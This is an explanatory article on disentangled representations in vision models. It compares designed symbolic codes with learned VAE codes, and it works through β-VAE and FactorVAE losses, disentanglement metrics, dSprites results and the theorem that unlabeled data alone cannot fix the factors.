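# Symbolic and neural disentanglement: explicit object properties versus learned codes

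## Two ways to separate an object's properties

In computer vision, disentanglement means separating a scene's properties within the numbers that a neural network computes from an image. The network turns the image into a shorter list of numbers, called a code or representation, which its later stages use in place of the pixels. A factor of variation is a property that can change from image to image while the others stay fixed, such as an object's horizontal position or size. A code is roughly disentangled when different parts of it represent different factors.

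Researchers separate an object's properties in two ways. In neural disentanglement, they train a network so that separate parts of its code represent separate factors, without specifying which part represents which factor. In symbolic disentanglement, they assign each chosen property its own variable before training, so the network only has to find the value. The two approaches reflect an older choice between representations that people design and representations that a network learns from data. *Disentangled Representations in Neural Models* (2016) describes designed representations as reusable and easy to interpret. Learned representations require no expert knowledge and, with enough data, perform better on practically every task.

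### One square, two codes

A black image of 64 by 64 pixels might contain one white square, centred 20 pixels from the left edge and 40 from the top, with 12-pixel sides and a rotation of 30 degrees. Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017) generated images much like this one for *dSprites*, a dataset for testing disentanglement. It contains squares, ellipses and hearts at 32 horizontal positions, 32 vertical positions, 6 sizes and 40 angles. Every combination occurs once, which makes 737,280 images, 245,760 of them squares.

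Each image has 4,096 pixels, but four numbers are enough to redraw our square: 20, 40, 12 and 30. These numbers, each labeled with the property it describes, are one code for the square.

In *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning*, Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2016) obtained a learned code from the same kind of images. They trained a network with a ten-number code, without labels, and then checked which numbers responded to which property. Five of the numbers encoded the properties, and the other five carried almost no information. The table compares the two codes. The allocation of numbers to properties is the one Higgins and colleagues found, but the values in the last column are invented for illustration.

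| Property | Named code | Learned ten-number code |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | x = 20 | number 7 = −0.7 |
| Vertical position | y = 40 | number 5 = 0.4 |
| Side length | side = 12 | number 4 = −1.1 |
| Angle | angle = 30° | numbers 2 and 9 = −0.5 and 0.9 |
| None | (no variable) | numbers 1, 3, 6, 8 and 10 ≈ 0 |

This is a favourable example of a learned code. When Higgins and colleagues removed the training pressure that favours separation, the same network learned a dense, entangled code. Moving the square sideways can then change many of the ten numbers at once, so no row of the table would have just one entry.

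### Encoders, decoders, slots and boxes

Both kinds of code usually come from an autoencoder. Its encoder turns an image into a code, and its decoder turns the code back into an image. Training adjusts both to reduce the difference between the redrawn image and the original. A latent variable is a number or group of numbers in the code that the encoder has to infer because nobody observes it directly.

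In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder produces a probability distribution over codes, and the decoder redraws the image from a code sampled from it. The designer also chooses a prior, the distribution that the latent variables should follow before any image comes in. The usual prior is a separate bell curve around zero for each latent variable. Training pulls the codes towards this prior, which is why the learned values above hover around zero instead of running from 0 to 64.

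When a scene has several objects, such as two squares, a single flat vector must either mix them up or give each its own set of numbers. *Explicitly Disentangled Representations in Object-Centric Learning* (Majellaro, Collu and colleagues, 2024) points out that even with separate numbers, the two squares would have no shared features for a common property such as position. Many models therefore divide the code into slots, which are vectors that each represent one object and all have the same layout. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) explains that relations such as "bigger than" or "left of" can apply to any pair of objects only if all objects share a format.

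A bounding box is the smallest upright rectangle that encloses an object, described by its position and size. Some models infer a box and an appearance for each object, then redraw the scene by placing each appearance in its box. The size of the box may differ from the size a person has in mind for the object. Our square has 12-pixel sides, but it is tilted, so its box is about 16 pixels wide.

### Variable binding and value inference

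In *Generative Neurosymbolic Machines*, Jiang and Ahn (2020) explain the difference between the two approaches by splitting the encoder's work into variable binding, which determines what property a variable stands for, and value inference, which finds that variable's value for a given image. In the learned code above, "number 7 is horizontal position" is a binding, and "number 7 is −0.7 here" is an inferred value. The binding is fixed once training ends, while the value varies from image to image. A VAE has to learn both jointly from the same reconstructions.

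Jiang and Ahn define a symbolic representation as a latent variable with a meaning of its own, assigned to it independently of the other variables. Their example is an object's x-coordinate. The encoder outputs a number z, which has a bell curve as its prior, and the model converts it into a column of the image:

column = 64 × sigmoid(z)

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. It maps z = 0 to 0.5, which corresponds to column 32, the middle of the image. Our square, at column 20, needs z ≈ −0.79.

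The network can learn the square's position without position labels. The drawing step gives z its meaning by placing the object at the column the formula gives. If the encoder outputs 0 for our image, the decoder draws the square 12 pixels too far to the right, and training corrects the encoder to reduce the reconstruction error. The encoder has to learn only the value of z, which Jiang and Ahn expect to make learning easier.

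An ordinary VAE has no such formula. Its decoder is a general-purpose network that can read horizontal position from number 7, number 3, or a blend of all ten, as long as the encoder stores it the same way. The prior pushes the numbers towards independence, and ideally one of them comes to encode the x-coordinate. Jiang and Ahn consider this hard to achieve in practice.

Both approaches use neural networks: the encoder that produces −0.79 is a trained network, like the encoder of a VAE. The difference is that in the symbolic approach the designer chooses what each variable means before training, while in the neural approach training determines the meaning. Many models combine the two, using named variables for an object's position and size and a learned appearance vector for properties without their own variable, such as texture.

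The vocabulary is not settled. Majellaro and colleagues call disentanglement "explicit" when the designer knows before training which components will hold which factor. This is close to Jiang and Ahn's idea. *Fully Distributed, Flexible Compositional Visual Representations via Soft Tensor Products* (2024) applies "symbolic" to any code that gives each factor its own dimensions, which would include the learned code in the table. In *Symbolic Disentangled Representations for Images* (2024), "symbolic" means that each factor is a whole vector, as long as the object's code itself, and the object is the superposition of those vectors. Only Jiang and Ahn's sense, which stresses assigned meaning, separates designed codes from learned ones.

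### Local and distributed codes

The term "distributed" causes similar trouble. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) called a representation local when the network uses one computing element for each entity, and distributed when each entity is a pattern over many elements and each element helps represent many entities.

Whether a code counts as distributed therefore depends on which entities it is taken to represent. The learned code in the table is distributed if the entities are whole squares, since every square is a different pattern over the same few numbers, but it is nearly local if they are properties, with one number for x and one for y. The Soft Tensor Products paper uses the second sense when it calls disentangled codes "localist". That sense is also the relevant one for finding where a network stores an object's size. In this sense, a code is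 distributed if each property is spread over many numbers and each number helps represent several properties.

Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, an informal note on decomposing neural networks, compares ways to represent coloured shapes with on/off neurons. A network can have one neuron for each combination of colour and shape. It can have one neuron for each colour and one for each shape, which combine to describe an object; Olah calls this composition. Or it can use as few neurons as possible, so that four neurons distinguish sixteen coloured shapes, just as four bits can represent sixteen numbers.

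Representing the squares in dSprites takes 245,760 neurons with one neuron per combination of properties, but 110 (32 + 32 + 6 + 40) with one per value of each property. The tightest packing needs only 18, because 18 bits can distinguish 262,144 cases, but then no single neuron has a meaning a person could name. According to Olah, composition is the option that suits a human reader, who can learn a modest list of parts instead of an enormous list of combinations. However, according to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), trained networks often pack many unrelated concepts into one neuron, which makes the networks much harder to interpret.

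### Three requirements that often pass for one

The survey by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), *Disentangled Representation Learning*, gives the most widely used definition of a disentangled code: single latent variables respond to changes in single factors and hardly at all to changes in the others. It sounds like one requirement, but it is easy to read several into it. Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, pulled three apart, following much the same lines as Eastwood and Williams, who worked independently. A code is modular if each number carries information about at most one factor. It is compact if each factor sits in only one number, or a few. It is explicit if a simple function, typically a linear one, recovers the factor's value from the code. (This is not the "explicit" of Majellaro and colleagues, which concerns what the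 designer knows beforehand.)

The angle of a square shows why modularity and compactness are different. A square looks the same after a quarter turn, so an image shows its angle only within a 90-degree range. Squares at 1 degree and 89 degrees are two degrees away from looking identical, but a code that stores the angle as one number puts them at opposite ends of its scale. A code that stores two numbers, the cosine and sine of four times the angle, puts them close together, at (1.00, 0.07) and (1.00, −0.07).

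Our square, at 30 degrees, becomes (−0.50, 0.87). Both numbers depend only on the angle, so the code is modular. But neither number is enough to determine the angle, since the sine is 0.87 for a square at either 15 or 30 degrees. The code therefore fails a strict requirement of one number per factor.

Other combinations are possible too. The table lists some codes for the same square, with "simple" taken to mean linear.

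| Code | Each number carries one factor | Each factor sits in one number | Simple read-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, y, side, angle | yes | yes | yes |
| x, y, side, cosine and sine of 4 × angle | yes | no | yes |
| x + y, x − y, side, angle | no | no | yes |
| x and y packed into one number (2040), side, angle | no | yes | not for y |
| x under a scrambled numbering of the columns, y, side, angle | yes | yes | not for x |

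The cosine and sine get a "yes" because a single straight cut across the circle separates one angle from all the others, whereas on a one-number scale an angle in the middle needs a cut on either side. Recovering the angle in degrees still takes an arctangent, which is not linear. Ridgeway and Mozer make this point with a factor that has four values, and add that what counts as simple depends on how later stages of the network use the code.

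They conclude that disentanglement should be defined by modularity and explicitness, without requiring compactness. Their first argument is the sine and cosine example. Their second is that a network forced to find a minimal code has few acceptable solutions and can get stuck during training before it reaches one, whereas allowing some redundancy leaves many equally good solutions. They grant that compactness makes a code easier to interpret. Van Steenkiste, Locatello and colleagues (2019), in *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, report that most researchers accept modularity but that compactness remains in dispute.

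A definition from group theory, the mathematics of transformations such as shifting, scaling and turning, partly settles this. In Wang and colleagues' presentation, the code must split into parts so that each kind of transformation changes one part and leaves the others alone. When our square turns by 10 degrees, the cosine and sine pair moves 40 degrees around its circle while x, y and the side length stay the same, so the pair counts as a single part. *Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence* (2022) likewise describes disentangled codes as having a "position subspace" next to a "size subspace", and a subspace may contain several numbers. This definition keeps modularity without requiring one number per factor.

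The choice of requirement also affects which networks score well. According to van Steenkiste and colleagues, several common disentanglement scores mainly measure modularity, while others, including the mutual information gap, mainly measure compactness. For each factor, the mutual information gap compares the two latent variables that carry the most information about it and reports the difference in how much they carry. A sine and a cosine carry equal amounts of information about an angle, so a code that uses them has a gap of zero, the lowest possible score, even if the two variables encode nothing but the angle.

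In *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology*, Gupta, Gao and Tolooshams (2026) trained a β-VAE, a VAE with a stronger pull towards the prior, on images that varied in size and in hue, which is circular like an angle. They measured how much the best single latent variable revealed about hue, on a scale up to 1. The β-VAE reached 0.67, and their own method, in which they specified in advance that hue is circular, reached 0.89. The β-VAE's overall scores barely reflected this difference. The 0.67 shows only that no single latent variable holds all the information about hue, and a code that stored hue fully as a sine and a cosine would also score below 1. Such a code explains their dSprites result less easily, because when they scored angle and size as a pair, only one latent variable counted as active, so angle had no coordinate of its own.

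### What the difference means for reading a network

To find out what a network represents, a researcher can examine how a number in the code relates to the scene, or change the number and see how the decoder's output changes. Both methods are useful when the code is modular, because a change in number 7, for example, then reflects a change in only one property. A lack of compactness is usually just inconvenient, but it can mislead. If numbers 2 and 9 both encode a square's angle, a researcher who holds only number 2 fixed may wrongly assume that the square can't rotate.

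Explicitness can be the most misleading of the three requirements when considered alone. Researchers often study a code by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from it. A linear probe for x does perfectly on the code x + y, x − y, although neither number stands for x. Olah describes a similar case, a network with one neuron for each combination of colour and shape. A linear probe detects "red" in this network, although nothing in it could fairly be called a "red" feature. The requirements can also conflict in practice. When Ridgeway and Mozer tested β-VAEs on images of video-game characters, a stronger pull towards the prior made the codes more modular but less explicit.

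Even with a good learned code, a reader can need to know an object's shape before they can interpret the value for its angle. In the network of Higgins and colleagues, the numbers for the angle went through one cycle per full turn for a heart, two for an oval and four for a square. *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) reports the same pattern for ovals and squares and suggests that the models had found a shorter code by exploiting the shapes' symmetry. As a result, the same value stands for one angle if the shape is a square and another if it is a heart.

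With a learned code, researchers must work out after training which part of the code holds which factor. A symbolic design removes much of this work, which Majellaro and colleagues list among the benefits of knowing the assignment beforehand. But Hinton and colleagues warned in 1986 that, although people find it easier to think they understand a network when they have put in all the connections by hand, "this understanding can often be illusory" if the network's behavior depends on the whole pattern of interactions. In a bounding-box model, each variable is named for what the decoder does with it. The name does not guarantee that the encoder supplies the right value, or that the appearance vector carries no trace of the same property.

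## How a variational autoencoder learns separate factors

A VAE is trained on images to minimise a single loss, and nothing in its training refers to position or size. If a latent variable ends up encoding a square's horizontal position, this must result from the loss, the network's design and the images.

### The two parts of the loss

For each image x, the encoder outputs two numbers per latent variable, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. They define a bell curve, and the VAE draws a value from it by adding noise to the mean:

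z = μ + σ × ε

Here ε is a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The decoder turns the drawn values into a probability, for each pixel, that the pixel is white. With q(z|x) for the encoder's bell curves and p(z) for the prior, the loss for one image is

loss = −log p(x|z) + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The reconstruction error is −log p(x|z) averaged over the random draws. For a black-and-white image, it is a sum over all 4,096 pixels. A white pixel adds 0.11 nats if the decoder gives it a 90% chance of being white, and 0.69 nats if the chance is 50%. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

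The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the encoder's bell curves with the prior. It is zero when the two match, and it grows as the curves become narrower or move away from zero.

These two quantities are added to give the training images a high probability, not to produce disentanglement. *Recent Advances in Autoencoder-Based Representation Learning* (Tschannen, Bachem and Lucic, 2018) explains that this is the purpose of a VAE. That probability is too hard to compute directly, but its negative logarithm is never larger than the loss, so a low loss guarantees a high probability.

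### What a latent variable costs

For bell curves the KL divergence has a simple formula, with a separate cost for each latent variable:

cost = ½ (μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

A latent variable with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image adds no penalty to the loss, but it also gives the decoder no information about the image. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, call such variables passive and the others active. In the learned code for our square, the five numbers near zero were passive.

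Suppose an active variable has σ = 0.1, and μ varies between images so that μ² averages 0.99. Its average KL penalty is ½ (0.99 + 0.01 + 4.61 − 1), or about 2.3 nats. This is about ln 10, which makes sense because noise a tenth as wide as the overall spread lets the decoder distinguish roughly ten levels. If the encoder halves σ and the overall spread stays the same, the penalty rises by ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

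The variable stays in use only if it saves more than 2.3 nats of reconstruction error. Position easily saves more than that. Suppose the code leaves the horizontal position of an upright square with 12-pixel sides uncertain between two neighbouring columns. The decoder then has to give 24 edge pixels a 50% chance each, which adds 24 × 0.69, or 16.6 nats, of reconstruction error. Halving σ would remove the uncertainty for a penalty of 0.69 nats.

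Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, put a multiplier on the KL divergence:

loss = reconstruction error + β × KL divergence

With β = 1 this is an ordinary VAE. With β = 4, our active variable adds 9.2 nats to the loss instead of 2.3, and each halving of σ adds 2.8 instead of 0.69. Encoding position still lowers the total loss. But if halving σ for the angle would resolve the uncertainty in only three pixels, it cuts the reconstruction error by 2.1 nats, which lowers the total loss at β = 1 but raises it at β = 4. This fits Higgins and colleagues' observation that a higher β often gave blurrier images and that the code sometimes lost factors that change few pixels.

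"β-VAE: Learning Basic Visual Concepts with a Constrained Variational Framework" derives β by treating training as a constrained problem, in which the network must reconstruct the images as well as possible while keeping the KL divergence below some limit. Each limit corresponds to a value of β. The best value could not be calculated in advance because it depends on the dataset and the network, and codes with more latent variables needed a higher β. For a given code size, disentanglement was best at intermediate values of β. The network had more capacity than it needed when β was too low, and it learned an entangled code. If β was too high, the code had too little capacity to hold every factor, so the network mixed factors together to preserve what it could.

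*Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, a 2018 follow-up, also treats β as a limit on the code's capacity. The resulting training method, as Wang and colleagues describe it, replaces β × KL with γ × |KL − C|, where γ is a fixed weight and the target C rises slowly from zero. At C = 2.3 nats, the code has enough capacity for one variable with σ = 0.1. When C is small, the code should first encode whatever reduces reconstruction error most, and it can add other factors as C grows.

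### Why a factor can end up in one variable

The penalty on information explains why a code uses little information, but not why horizontal position should have its own variable. If x and y are horizontal and vertical position, the code (x + y, x − y) contains the same information as (x, y). It is the same code rotated by 45 degrees, rescaled and flipped.

Rolínek and colleagues show that rotating every code would leave the loss exactly the same if the encoder could output any bell curve, including ones slanted across several variables. The usual prior looks the same from every direction, and the decoder could undo the rotation.

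A standard VAE does not allow slanted curves because its encoder outputs one σ per latent variable, which makes the noise in each variable independent of the noise in the others (a diagonal covariance). Rolínek and colleagues assume that researchers chose the diagonal covariance for computational convenience, hence the "by accident" in their title.

Their worked example has a decoder with two latent variables, a and b, and three outputs: 4a + b, −3a + b and 5a − b. Noise in a has a large effect on the outputs (4² + 3² + 5² = 50), while noise in b has a small one (1 + 1 + 1 = 3). The expected squared error from the noise is therefore

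50σₐ² + 3σ_b²

If the amount of information in the code is fixed, so is the product σₐσ_b. The encoder does best by encoding a precisely and leaving b noisy, which brings the error down to 24.5 × σₐσ_b. If the code is rotated by 45 degrees, each new variable is a blend of a and b, the two effects become 30.5 and 22.5, and the lowest possible error is 52.4 × σₐσ_b. The rotated code carries the same amount of information, but its error is more than twice as large because it has no unimportant variable to leave noisy.

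More generally, they prove that the noise does the least damage when the latent variables change the image in non-overlapping (orthogonal) ways. The proof assumes that every variable is clearly active or passive. This assumption implies that a simplified KL divergence should be close to the real one, and in their test on dSprites it stayed within 3% for more than 90% of training.

They also tested the explanation by removing the restriction. On dSprites, a β-VAE with the usual diagonal covariance scored 0.33 on a version of the mutual information gap, which runs from 0 to 1. The same model with a full covariance, which allows slanted curves, scored 0.12, close to the 0.09 of a plain autoencoder with no noise or prior. This is good evidence that the diagonal covariance matters, but weaker evidence that it's enough, since 0.33 is a low score and varied by about 0.15 between runs.

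The argument also depends on the factors having different effects on the image. Moving an upright square one pixel to the right changes as many pixels as moving it one pixel down. When two effects are equal and do not overlap, rotating the code does not change how much damage the noise does. The diagonal covariance alone therefore does not explain the result of Higgins and colleagues, who found that the position variables usually lined up with the horizontal and vertical axes but noted that this was not guaranteed.

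### Total correlation

Another explanation starts from the codes of all the images taken together. Pooling the encoder's bell curves over the whole dataset gives one distribution, q(z). Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, use it to split the average KL divergence into I(x; z) and KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)). Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, split it further, into three parts:

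average KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) = I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ ∏ q(zⱼ)) + Σ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ))

- I(x; z) is the mutual information between image and code, or how much the code reveals about which image it came from.
- KL(q(z) ‖ ∏ q(zⱼ)) is the total correlation. It compares the real distribution of codes with the one that would result if each latent variable kept its own distribution but had no connection to the others. It is zero only if the variables are independent.
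- Σ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ)) compares each latent variable's own distribution with the prior.

β-VAE multiplies all three by the same number. That includes the mutual information, which the decoder needs, and Kim and Mnih blame this for the poorer reconstructions.

The position of a square shows why singling out the total correlation can help. Suppose a square is equally likely to appear anywhere in a square field. Its coordinates x and y are then independent, so the code (x, y) has a total correlation of zero. In the code (x + y, x − y), the two numbers are dependent, because x + y is extreme only in a corner, where x − y must be close to zero. Their total correlation is 1 − ln 2, or about 0.31 nats.

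This difference doesn't help a β-VAE under a pure rotation. The distributions of x + y and x − y are closer to bell curves than those of x and y, so the third part of the sum falls by the same 0.31 nats, cancelling it. A separate penalty on total correlation does favour x and y. A penalty on ordinary correlation would not, because x + y and x − y are uncorrelated even though they are dependent. DIP-VAE, another variant that Wang and colleagues describe, works with covariances, so it can't detect this dependence.

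Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE keeps the ordinary VAE loss and adds the total correlation, multiplied by a weight γ. Chen and colleagues' β-TCVAE also penalises total correlation but estimates it differently. Total correlation can't be computed exactly in practice, because q(z) averages the encoder's distributions for hundreds of thousands of images.

FactorVAE uses a second network, the discriminator, to estimate the total correlation between the latent variables. Chen and colleagues' method needs no such network. To train the discriminator, FactorVAE takes a batch of codes and shuffles each latent variable separately across the images, so that each shuffled code combines values from different images. Shuffling preserves the distribution of each variable but removes the dependence between them. The discriminator learns to tell real codes from shuffled ones, and its success indicates how dependent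 the variables are. Kim and Mnih found that their discriminator consistently underestimated the total correlation, although the true value still fell during training.

A code can have low total correlation without being disentangled. If the encoder outputs the prior for every image, the total correlation is zero, but the code carries no information about the image. Even an informative code with independent variables can mix the factors, for reasons given in the next section.

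### How researchers score disentanglement

Higgins and colleagues proposed a disentanglement score in the 2017 paper. They pick a factor, such as size, and generate pairs of images that share its value but differ at random in everything else. They encode both images, take the absolute difference in each latent variable, and average over many pairs. If one variable encodes only size, its average difference is close to zero. They then train a linear classifier to predict from these averages which factor the pairs shared, and its accuracy is the score.

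Kim and Mnih found a flaw in this score. They trained a β-VAE on dSprites that encoded horizontal position, vertical position and size but ignored the angle. It still scored 100% on a test that left out shape, because the classifier could identify the angle by elimination. If none of the other three factors was shared, the shared factor had to be the angle.

The replacement metric, the FactorVAE score, also starts from images that share one factor, but it finds the latent variable that varies least among them, relative to its usual spread. Each batch of images counts as one vote linking that variable to the shared factor. If variable 4 varies least whenever size is fixed, it gets votes for size. The metric then matches each variable to the factor for which it has the most votes, and the score is the share of votes that agree with these matches. Unlike the earlier metric, it gives no credit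 for identifying a factor by elimination when the code ignores that factor.

The score may penalize angles too heavily. The numbers that represent angle in a learned code can cycle at a different rate for each shape, so they can change with the shape even when the angle is fixed.

The mutual information gap, which Chen and colleagues introduced, needs no classifier. For each factor, it finds the two latent variables that carry the most information about that factor, then divides the difference between those two amounts by the information needed to specify the factor. Horizontal position in dSprites has 32 equally common values, so specifying it takes 3.47 nats. If the best variable carries 3.0 nats about it and the second-best carries 0.5, the gap is 2.5 / 3.47, or 0.72. The score is the average gap over all factors.

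Eastwood and Williams's DCI framework has three scores: disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. These correspond closely to modularity, compactness and explicitness, respectively. Kim and Mnih describe training a regression model to predict the true factors from the code. The model's weights give the disentanglement and completeness scores, and the accuracy of its predictions gives the informativeness score.

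All these scores need ground truth, but not in the same form:

| Score | What it needs |
|---|---|
| 2017 β-VAE score | pairs of images that share one known factor while the others vary |
| FactorVAE score | batches of images that share one known factor while the others vary |
| Mutual information gap | the true value of every scored factor for each image |
| DCI | the true value of every scored factor for each image, and a choice of regression model |

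A simulator can supply all of this. It is much harder with ordinary images, and Kim and Mnih point out that holding one factor fixed may be impossible if the dataset lacks some combinations of factors. Without known factors, researchers had to change one latent variable at a time and inspect the redrawn images.

### The first results on dSprites

dSprites contains every combination of its factors once, so the factors are independent. Neighbouring values of a factor differ by as few pixels as the resolution allows, so changes look smooth.

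On the 2017 score, Higgins and colleagues reported 99.23% for a β-VAE with β = 4, against 61.58% for an ordinary VAE and 44.14% for an untrained one. InfoGAN, another method that learned without labels, reached 73.5%. DC-IGN, which had some supervision, reached 99.3%. Principal component analysis, a much older method that finds the directions along which the images vary most, scored 84.9%, well above the ordinary VAE.

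Because of the loophole, the 99% score can't show on its own that the code captured every factor, although at the time the problem looked solved. Higgins and colleagues also had plots of their network's latent variables, which showed the same division among position, size and rotation as in the learned code for our square, but even they called the result "good (while not perfect)".

Kim and Mnih reported more modest results. On their own score, averaged over ten runs, the best β-VAE reached about 0.73 and the best FactorVAE about 0.82, with nearly the same reconstruction error. This supports penalising total correlation separately. Both models captured position and size but did poorly on angle and shape. Shape was especially hard because it has three discrete values, while the latent variables are continuous.

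Kim and Mnih also tried 3D Shapes, a set of 480,000 rendered scenes with different shapes, sizes, colours and viewing angles. The best runs of both methods scored a perfect 1.00, but across many runs both had trouble separating shape from size. Kim and Mnih thought their definition of disentanglement, which assumes independent factors, suited synthetic data better than most realistic datasets.

### When a higher β made things worse

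In *Analyzing disentanglement of visual objects in semi-supervised neural networks*, Zaharia, Peters and colleagues (2019) tested β-VAEs on images that are in some ways even simpler than dSprites. Each image showed a white circle in front of a larger, blurred round blob. The positions of both objects varied between images, but their size and brightness stayed the same. A perfect code therefore needed only four numbers, for the horizontal and vertical position of each object.

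A four-layer encoder trained with supervision separated the four factors perfectly, which showed that it could produce a disentangled code. The same encoder was then trained without supervision in a β-VAE, with a decoder of matching size and several values of β, and its codes were entangled. Raising β worsened the reconstructions and increased the entanglement.

The supervised test makes this result useful because it rules out the possibility that the encoder was too small or had the wrong structure. It suggests that the β-VAE's loss did not lead training to a solution the encoder could represent. The evidence is still thin, because the short published abstract gives no scores or values of β. All the values could also have been past the peak of the inverted U, where a higher β only removes information.

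Another possible reason is that a round object changes the picture by the same amount whichever way it moves, so the argument from noise gives no reason to expect horizontal and vertical axes over any others. Zaharia and colleagues concluded that the network needed further built-in assumptions, and suggested separating an object's lasting properties from its motion over time.

### Letting training choose β

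Several later variants try to avoid the search for a good β. In Mogultay Ozcan, Kalkan and Yarman-Vural (2025), in *L-VAE*, the network learns it along with everything else. The loss has two extra trainable numbers, s₀ and s₁:

loss = reconstruction error / s₀² + KL divergence / s₁² + s₀² + s₁²

The last two entries keep training from making s₀ and s₁ very large, which would shrink the rest of the loss towards zero. The effective β is s₀² / s₁². On dSprites it was 1.39, far below the 4 used in the 2017 paper. On three datasets of more complex scenes it was 1.05, 2.34 and 0.95. The last value is below the 1 of an ordinary VAE, which counts somewhat against the idea that disentanglement needs extra pressure towards the prior.

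The table shows their dSprites results. ControlVAE is an earlier method that adjusts β during training to hold the KL divergence at a chosen target.

| Model | Reconstruction error (lower is better) | FactorVAE score | Mutual information gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 12.46 | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| β-VAE, β = 2 | 25.04 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| β-VAE, β = 1.39 | 18.13 | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| ControlVAE | 28.00 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
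| L-VAE | 21.14 | 0.77 | 0.30 |

L-VAE gets slightly better FactorVAE scores than a β-VAE with β = 2, and loses less detail. The differences are small, and the paper gives no spread across repeated runs. Kim and Mnih reported about 0.82 for FactorVAE seven years earlier, though with a different set-up.

The β-VAE with β fixed at 1.39 tests whether learning β during training helps, or whether only its final value matters. On dSprites, learning β nearly doubled the mutual information gap, but the fixed version reconstructed the images better (the paper's discussion has this backwards). Results on the other datasets are inconclusive. On one, the fixed version had a higher FactorVAE score, 0.65 against 0.47, while on another the learned version scored higher, 0.61 against 0.52.

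Even with a learned β, Mogultay Ozcan and colleagues still needed labels. They gave each network as many latent variables as its dataset had labelled factors, and they chose the batch size and training length using the 2017 β-VAE score, which requires known factors.

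## Why the data alone do not determine the factors

A VAE learns from unlabeled images. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that such images alone do not determine a disentangled code. For any code that separates the factors, there are others that mix them and fit the images equally well.

### A rotated code that fits equally well

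Suppose every image shows one square, and its horizontal position p and size s vary independently. Each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so p = 1 is somewhat to the right of centre and s = 0 is the average size. The code (p, s) is perfectly disentangled. Rotating it by 45 degrees gives a new code (u, v):

u = 0.71p − 0.71s

v = 0.71p + 0.71s

A square with position 1 and size 0 now has the code (0.71, 0.71). Raising v by 1 increases both position and size by 0.71. Raising u by 1 moves the square right by 0.71 and shrinks it by 0.71, so neither number represents position or size alone.

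The images give no reason to reject this code. As with the rotations discussed earlier, its distribution is unchanged (u and v are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and the decoder can undo the rotation. The two models therefore produce the same images with the same probabilities.

In the earlier example with (x + y, x − y), a penalty on total correlation could detect the mixing because x and y were spread evenly over a square field. Other mixtures escape that penalty. One converts each evenly spread variable to a bell curve by matching percentiles, rotates the pair by 45 degrees, and converts back. For example, a square at the 84th percentile for position and the 50th for size becomes (1, 0) on the bell curves, then (0.71, 0.71) after the rotation, and ends up at the 76th percentile of both new variables. The new variables are evenly spread and independent, so their total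 correlation is zero, yet each still mixes position with size.

### What the theorem covers

The theorem applies to any set of two or more independent latent variables z with a probability density. It establishes that there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, although almost everywhere

∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j

A small change in any one of the old variables, z, changes all the new ones, f(z). If a method recovers z, its code is therefore entangled with respect to f(z). Since z and f(z) could equally well have generated the images, the method cannot determine which of them did.

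The proof assumes that the latent variables are independent, that the method receives only single images without labels, and that nothing restricts the model or the dataset. Locatello and colleagues expected a similar result for dependent variables but did not prove one. The result holds even with infinitely many images, as *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out, so more data would not help. Hyvärinen and Pajunen had reached a similar conclusion in 1999 for nonlinear independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to recover independent signals from a mixture. The main novelty of the 2018 proof was an explicit way to construct the fully entangled alternative.

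The theorem concerns what can be inferred from images when every decoder is equally acceptable, so it does not show that a VAE must fail on dSprites or any other particular dataset. A real network reaches some solutions more easily than others, and these preferences, called inductive biases, may happen to suit the data. Locatello and colleagues conclude that success needs a model that favours particular solutions and a dataset for which those solutions are correct.

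The theorem also does not rule out named variables. Jiang and Ahn's decoder places the object by a fixed formula, a restriction from the designer that the theorem does not assume. The decoder cannot undo a rotation of the code before doing so, so a rotated code would put the square in the wrong place.

### Twelve thousand trained models

To test how well the biases of ordinary VAEs work, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets. Four were dSprites and altered versions of it, with coloured shapes, noisy backgrounds or backgrounds taken from Munch's *The Scream*. They compared six methods: β-VAE, its variant with a slowly rising capacity target, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and two forms of DIP-VAE. They trained each method at six penalty strengths, with 50 random seeds for each. The seeds determine chance elements of training such as the starting weights. All models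 used the same network architecture and a ten-number code.

On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed. In many cases, a model with a poor setting but a lucky seed scored higher than one with a good setting and an unlucky seed.

This would matter less if researchers could recognise a good run without labels. Locatello and colleagues compared disentanglement scores with several label-free quantities, including reconstruction error, KL divergence and total loss, but found no clear pattern. They also used labels to choose a method and penalty strength on one dataset, then tried the same choice elsewhere. The table shows how often the chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly selected model.

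| Where the chosen setting was tested | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Same dataset, same disentanglement score | 80.7% |
| Same dataset, different score | 62.6% |
| Different dataset, same score | 59.3% |
| Different dataset, different score | 54.9% |

A random choice would succeed about half the time, so transferring settings to a new dataset helped only a little. The 80.7% success rate depends on having labels for the dataset in question, and even then the selection finds a good setting without identifying which runs are good.

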